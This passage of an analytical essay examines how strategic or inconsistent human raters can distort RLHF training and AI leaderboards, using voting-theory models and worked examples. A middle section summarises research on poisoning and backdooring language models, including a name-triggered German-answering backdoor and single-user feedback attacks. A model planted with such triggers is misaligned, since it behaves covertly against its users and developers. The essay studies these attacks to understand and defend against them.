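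If a few raters do misreport, each has more influence than a voter in a large electorate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that even one strategic rater can severely damage the results of existing methods. Misreporting could also harm users who gave no feedback, even if it benefits every rater.

Honest reports from the wrong mix of people can do similar damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 of 100 customers each lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20 each gain 10. Mentioning it would raise total utility by 120 points, but honest comparisons would go 80 to 20 against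 it.

### Ratings without a stable preference behind them

We can tell that someone misreported only if we know what an honest report would have been. Researchers knew this in the laboratory elections because they assigned the preferences. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who rate AI systems often have no settled preference to report.

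In two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the same people rated very similar items more than once. Their ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, the threshold for counting them as inconsistent, in 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a reworded version.

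Such errors matter more when they don't cancel out, and in PluriHarms they didn't. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority changed from harmful to not harmful, or the reverse, on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

This figure doesn't mean that 18.6 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues chose data sets where they could measure consistency, and they leave open how common the problem is elsewhere and whether removing these raters would improve the reward model. They accept that many tasks probably measure real preferences, especially those with a clearly better answer.

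Even so, the finding makes the effect of misreporting hard to measure. If a developer's choice of honest raters can flip nearly a fifth of the labels, then the aggregate target is uncertain by about that much on such questions. An observer also can't easily tell from the ratings alone whether someone who gave 100 and then 0 was lying, careless or unsure.

### Whether honest data dilutes false data

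In most voting models, a few false ballots matter less as the number of honest voters grows. Experiments on data poisoning, in which someone adds harmful examples to training data, suggest that this may not always hold for AI systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of very different sizes to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

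*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the copy answered in German for 72 per cent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

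Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast with the poisoned ones. The number task and the name always appeared together in the poisoned lists, so the model could not learn from those lists alone which of the two went with the German-speaking author. The clean lists included the task without the name, which left the name as the distinguishing feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names or replaced all the clean lists with unrelated instructions.

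This is only indirect evidence about misreported preferences. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poisoned data that the researchers had built around a trigger. The models learned from example answers rather than from comparisons between answers. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request. Ordinary false comparisons probably lose influence when honest people judge the same answers.

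The qualification about the same answers matters because the clean data in the German experiment never included the name Michael. Honest voters in an election judge the same candidates as strategic voters, but in training a group could misreport on one subject that few other people rate, and honest ratings on other subjects wouldn't correct the result for that one. Those honest ratings might even help the system learn to treat that subject differently, if the effect Clarke and colleagues found extends to comparisons, which nobody has yet shown.

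### Public votes and leaderboards

Some decisions about AI systems resemble elections much more closely than training does. Developers can train a system to follow written principles, and Halpern and colleagues point out that these principles may themselves come from combining people's preferences. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used public input this way. If the public votes on a fixed list of principles, everyone judges the same options, organisers can publish running totals, and campaigners can tell supporters how to vote. The results for the chosen voting rule then apply much as they would in any other election. For example, under Borda, supporters of one principle could bury its main rival.

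Public leaderboards also closely resemble voting. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site combines these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, so Gölz and colleagues treat its ranking as a Borda count. The list of models is limited, and unlike most raters, users can see the current ranking. A supporter of one model who recognises a rival's answers could vote against them even when the other answer is worse. Hiding the names makes this harder, but it doesn't help if a model has a distinctive style.

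The choice of pairs also matters on a leaderboard. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often than others, which breaks the assumption that pairs are uniformly random. They prove that when the choice of one model in a pair depends on the other, the top-ranked model can be worse for the average user than another model by an arbitrarily large factor, even if every user votes honestly.

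## When misreporting would harm the target of a shared AI

Misreporting harms a shared AI system, as defined here, when it moves what the system learns away from the aggregate target that honest reports would have set. The harm is measured by the distance between the two, separately from any harm to particular principals. People can lie without moving the system at all, and a lie that does move it usually brings it closer to what somebody wants.

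### A scale of caution

Suppose an assistant has a single setting for caution. At 0 it helps with any request, and at 1 it refuses whenever there is the slightest risk. Each principal has a preferred level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The developer asks the principals for their preferred levels and sets the assistant to the mean of the reports, so the aggregate target is the mean of the levels the principals really want.

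| What people want | Who exaggerates | Trained level | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | Nobody | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | Both sides | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | Only the 0.7 side | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 80 per cent 0.4, 20 per cent 0.9 | Nobody | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80 per cent 0.4, 20 per cent 0.9 | Only the 0.9 side | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 80 per cent 0.4, 20 per cent 0.9 | Both sides | 0.40 | 0.10 |

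In the evenly split group, one side reports 0 and the other reports 1, so the exaggerations cancel out. If only the 0.7 side exaggerates, nothing offsets it.

In the other group, the minority reports 1, which contributes 0.2 to the mean. The majority can then get exactly the 0.4 it wants by reporting 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 adds the other 0.2. The minority can't raise the mean any further, since it is already reporting the maximum.

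These figures depend only on the shares, so they are the same for ten people and for ten million. A single vote almost never changes the outcome of a large election, but every report moves a mean slightly, so anyone who wants a different result has some reason to exaggerate, however large the group.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that when people report strategically and their reports are averaged, there is exactly one equilibrium result, and most people report one end of the scale or the other. In a large group, the result is the level that equals the share of people who want a higher one. If that share drops from above the level to below it at some point, as it does at 0.4 in the second group, the result is that point.

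When the 0.7 side exaggerates alone, it ends up 0.05 from the level it wants instead of 0.2, while the honest side ends up 0.35 away instead of 0.2. The average distance stays at 0.2, so exaggerating only shifts loss from one side to the other, as some strategic school lists did. In the 80–20 group, when everyone reports strategically, the average distance falls from 0.16 to 0.10, but the assistant moves away from the target.

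The mean is the best target if we judge outcomes by squared distance, which gives large misses disproportionate weight. By that measure, strategic play does make the 80–20 group worse off, raising the average squared distance from 0.04 to 0.05. Someone who cares about plain distances would have chosen a different target.

### What a median would do

The developer could use the median report instead. Nobody could then gain by lying about her level, just as nobody can gain by lying when the middle voter's favourite is elected. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) classes the median as non-manipulable and the average as manipulable.

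In the 80–20 group the median is 0.4, the same level that strategic play reaches under the mean. It misses the target by 0.1 even though everyone is honest. The result would be the same if the minority wanted 0.5 or 1 instead of 0.9, because the median doesn't depend on how far the minority is from the majority.

The evenly split group is harder to handle because its two middle reports are 0.3 and 0.7. If the developer uses the lower one, the assistant is 0.2 from the target, and one person changing sides would move it to 0.7. Averaging the two gives 0.5, but then the people at 0.7 can report 1 and get 0.65, just as they could under the mean.

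In both groups, a manipulation-proof median ends up no closer to the target than the strategic results in the table. It makes the assistant's behaviour easier to predict and protects honest people from strategic ones, which may justify the distance from the target. But a developer who wants the mean accepts that distance whether or not anyone would have lied.

### How one strategic rater can ruin the result

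Real feedback covers many features of an answer at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Buening and colleagues, models this with k raters who each compare n pairs of answers. Each rater gives every feature a weight, and her utility from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. Her choices between answers follow Bradley-Terry probabilities. A strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights, up to a maximum strength B. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest average utility.

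Buening and colleagues use small examples to show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. In one example, one rater cares only about a feature we can call detail, and another cares only about warmth. Answer X scores 1/2 on both features, while answer Y scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth.

| First rater's report | Apparent total for X | Apparent total for Y | Chosen answer | True total |
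|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail, indifferent to warmth (honest) | 1 | 3/4 | X | 1 |
| Likes detail, dislikes warmth | 1/2 | 3/4 | Y | 3/4 |

The first rater's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

In a more extreme construction, one strategic rater out of k destroys almost all of the achievable welfare. The honest raters all value a feature that only answer X has. Answer Y gives the strategic rater a tiny benefit and the others almost nothing, but it has a lot of another feature that nobody values. The strategic rater claims to like that feature as strongly as the model allows, so the developer chooses Y.

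### Whether the result survives many raters

The construction works for any number of raters k, but only because each honest rater's preference gets weaker as k grows. Each honest rater values the good feature at B/(k − 1), so their values add up to B, the strongest preference the strategic rater can report. With 1,001 raters, each honest rater's preference is a thousandth as strong as the strategic rater's false report.

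If honest preferences keep a fixed strength, a single liar soon fails as the number of honest raters grows. For example, if each honest rater values the good feature at a tenth of B, one liar can outweigh ten of them but not eleven. The proof also sums the raters' utilities, although the paper defines welfare as an average. With an average, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k, though it is still nearly all the welfare the group could have had.

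Three other assumptions matter. The strategic rater loses nothing by lying about the third feature, because no one, including her, cares about it. The developer estimates each rater's weights from unlimited data, so a strong claim counts in full. The system always gives the answer with the highest total, so Y can replace X with a very small lead.

The result therefore shows that a developer can't rule out severe damage from one person without knowing more about the raters. It gives no reason to expect such damage when many people care about the same question and mostly agree. But when large groups are almost evenly opposed, a few exaggerated reports could change the outcome, however many people take part.

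### The price of making honesty safe

Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof training method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of raters (a tenth with ten raters, for example).

The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance. A strategyproof method must then follow a single rater, choose between two fixed answers, or pick one of these procedures at random. Suppose every rater has a different favourite that is worthless to the others, but all of them like one compromise almost as much. The compromise is worth nearly 1 to every rater, while following any one rater gives her 1 and the others nothing.

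Their own method avoids this bound by assuming that the developer can set each feature independently. It estimates each rater's weights with a margin of error, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. In the one-liar construction, the median weight on the useless feature would stay at zero.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. With limited data, estimation errors leave a small possible gain, at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling n halves this limit. The limit also depends on how well each rater's comparisons cover all the behaviours the system might learn, because a lie could push the system towards any of them.

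The guarantee on welfare is more demanding. Leaving out logarithms and coverage, the loss is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. This requirement suits a small panel of dedicated raters better than a large group of people who each judge a few answers.

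The proof of the first part also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows, which is true for symmetric preferences but not for skewed ones. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give caution a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so maximum caution gives the highest average welfare. But the median is −0.1, so the method would choose minimum caution, and adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this.

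The assumption that features are independent is also strong, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) shows what can go wrong when features compete for a fixed total. Five people divide 100 units among three projects, and the rule takes the median for each project and scales the results to add up to 100. One person wants 20, 20 and 60. If everyone is honest, the result is 12.5, 12.5 and 75, but she can get exactly what she wants by reporting 35, 35 and 30. In the paper's laboratory experiment, nobody managed to exploit such opportunities.

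Payments can also discourage lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) reports experiments with Llama-2 7B, a fairly small language model, in which participants could gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the paper's payment scheme, they always did best by reporting honestly. Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical.

### When ordinary training gives little reason to lie

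Ordinary training may be less vulnerable than these constructions suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses the standard approach of fitting one model to everybody's comparisons. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features and that requests in training resemble those in use. Under these assumptions, the system affects each person's welfare as if it picked a rater at random for each request and followed that rater's choice.

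If raters always choose the answer they prefer, no rater can gain by lying under this procedure. A false choice changes the result only when the system follows it, and then the rater gets the answer she likes less.

The analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues is consistent with the finding that fitted scores follow the Borda count, which rewards burying. Their analysis covers a system that chooses between two answers using the probabilities it has learned. Burying can help the person who does it once the developer trains the system further towards the single highest-scoring answer, because all the answers then compete for the same place.

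If the assistant picked a principal at random for each request and used her level on the caution scale, it would hit the target of 0.5 on average in both groups, and nobody could gain by exaggerating. However, it would never use a level of 0.5 for any single request. In the evenly split group, it would use 0.3 for half the requests and 0.7 for the rest, which is a poor substitute if people value a consistent compromise.

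Real raters sometimes hesitate, which restores a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a rater's chance of choosing an answer depends on how strongly she prefers it, she always gains by acting as if her preferences were stronger than they are, which she can do by choosing her preferred answer more consistently.

Suppose 80 raters slightly prefer a direct answer and choose it 55 per cent of the time, while 20 strongly prefer a cautious one and choose it 95 per cent of the time.

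| Who always chooses the preferred answer | How often the system gives the cautious answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 55 |
| Only the 20 | 56 |
| Only the 80 | 19 |
| Everybody | 20 |

The majority's exaggeration has a much larger effect, because people with weak preferences have the most room to exaggerate. If everyone already chooses decisively, they have almost no room to exaggerate, and the proof shows that the system must be close to one that nobody can manipulate.

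A system that follows random raters can, in the worst case, achieve almost none of the possible welfare. This happens when a small group feels strongly and a large majority weakly wants the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find such an extreme pattern in four sets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas about traffic accidents, and AI answers rated by 2,387 people. In each set, the strategyproof method lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. With AI answers, both this method and ordinary training still left some people worse off than random choices would have, even though the reports were honest.

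### One side exaggerates and the other does not

The conditions for harm follow from these models, but the evidence for them varies widely. When a developer uses the mean of people's reports and only one side exaggerates, the system moves by the exaggerators' share of the group multiplied by how far they change their reports. This holds as long as they don't overshoot the level they want. Half the group moving from 0.7 to 1 shifts the system by 0.15. A fifth moving from 0.9 to 1 shifts it by only 0.02, because people who already want something close to the maximum have little room to exaggerate.

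Laboratory evidence confirms that people exaggerate when the decision is the mean of their reports. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, members of five-person groups mostly reported extremes when the best strategy was easy to see, as in earlier experiments on a single scale. The median-based rule produced higher welfare, even though Puppe and Rollmann had chosen preferences for which both rules should give the same result in their most obvious equilibria. Mistakes in strategising therefore seem to lower welfare more than equilibrium models predict.

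It is much less clear how often only one side of a disagreement about AI would strategise. The Kiribati nominations show that organised groups can do this in politics. A campaign could organise one side of a dispute about an assistant in the same way, but this analogy doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Preferences are lopsided

When the target is the mean of people's reports and everyone reports strategically, the effect depends on where their preferences lie relative to the ends of the scale. Strategic reporting often does harm when preferences are skewed, as in the 80–20 group, but not always. If 80 per cent want 0.1 and 20 per cent want 0.6, honest reporting and fully strategic reporting both lead to 0.2.

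Misreporting can also cause harm when preferences are symmetric but not centered on the middle of the scale. Suppose half the group wants 0.7 and half wants 0.9, so the target is 0.8. The 0.9 side can raise its reports only to 1, while the 0.7 side has more room to lower its own. If the 0.9 side reports 1, the 0.7 side can report 0.4 and get exactly 0.7 instead of the target.

The mathematical evidence for this condition is strong, but it applies directly only to systems that average numerical reports. Many developers instead use comparisons, which limit how strongly one person can express a preference. A developer who averages ratings could use a sample of honest ratings to estimate the likely harm, by comparing the sample's mean with the level the equilibrium formula predicts.

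### The rule allows burying

Ordinary reward fitting can allow burying because of its link to the Borda count. Kim, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a group can gain from any kind of misreporting in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and let people with the same favourite misreport together. On average, this raised the chance of the system choosing their favourite by 6.1 percentage points under ordinary training and 1.2 points under Nash learning.

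A rule that Kim and colleagues designed reduced the gain to less than 0.1 points. In its basic form, the rule prevents a group from raising its favourite's chance of being chosen above (1 + the group's share of the population) ÷ 2, so a fifth of the raters could raise it to at most 60 per cent. But the basic form was worse at choosing films people liked. Its choices beat a random film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for ordinary training.

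These experiments used real preferences but simulated the lying, and they measured what the group gained, not how far the system moved from the target. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth* (2026), by Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, finds that under Borda the number of honest votes one lie can be worth is capped, and the cap doesn't grow with the electorate, unlike under most of the other rules studied. So one person who ranks a rival answer dishonestly low should matter less as more people rate the same answers. There is reasonable evidence that an organised group could gain by misreporting under a Borda-like rule, but little on whether real raters would do so.

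### Few people rate a question

Suppose three people rate how cautious the assistant should be on an unusual topic. Two want 0.3 and one wants 0.7, so the target, their average, is about 0.43. If the third person reports 1, the result rises by 0.1. With a hundred raters, the same lie would move it by only 0.003.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user's feedback could change a model's behaviour for all its users. This is the most direct experimental evidence for any of the conditions, but it shows only that a deliberate attempt can succeed, not how often this happens or how much honest feedback on the same question would prevent it.

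Evidence on deployed systems is more limited. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) cites a 2024 study of recommendation systems by Cen and colleagues, which has the phrase "users adapt their behavior to shape future content" in its title. Recommendation systems usually tailor results to each user, so this is stronger evidence that people respond strategically to algorithms than that they steer a shared system away from its target.

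When a few raters stand in for many other people, misreporting can improve the result. *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) studied representatives who vote on a single scale on behalf of others, and found that strategic votes often moved the result closer to the median of the whole population. If honest reports would be unrepresentative, a false one may partly correct for the people who are missing, but it may also move the result in the wrong direction.

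### People share no information

People who can't see how others report may exaggerate too much. If each majority member in the 80–20 group assumes that everyone else is honest, she expects a mean of 0.5 and reports 0 to pull it down. When the whole majority does this and the minority reports 1, the assistant ends up at 0.2, which is 0.3 below the target and lower than anyone wants.

Publishing the result may not fix this. If everyone sees 0.2 and responds at once, they all report 1, because they all want more caution. The next result is 1, so they all report 0, and the assistant swings between extremes. If people adjust a few at a time, they can settle at 0.4. A developer who publishes results between training rounds would do better to publish them often and change the system only slightly in each round.

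Ignorance can also protect the target, because people need information to strategise well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule", but this is a premise for design rather than a measured fact. How much a person needs to know depends on the rule. Under a mean, she only needs to know whether the result is above or below the level she wants. A median can be manipulated if people's preferences don't have a single peak, such as when someone prefers both extremes to the middle. But *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) shows that, with an odd number n of people, manipulating a median without risk requires knowing at least (n + 1)/2 of the other reports. In a group of 101, that is 51 of the other reports.

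The evidence for this condition is the weakest and, as in the laboratory elections, it is mixed. The effect on a shared AI would probably depend on who can see how the ratings are going. If only one side can, that side can exaggerate while the other stays honest.
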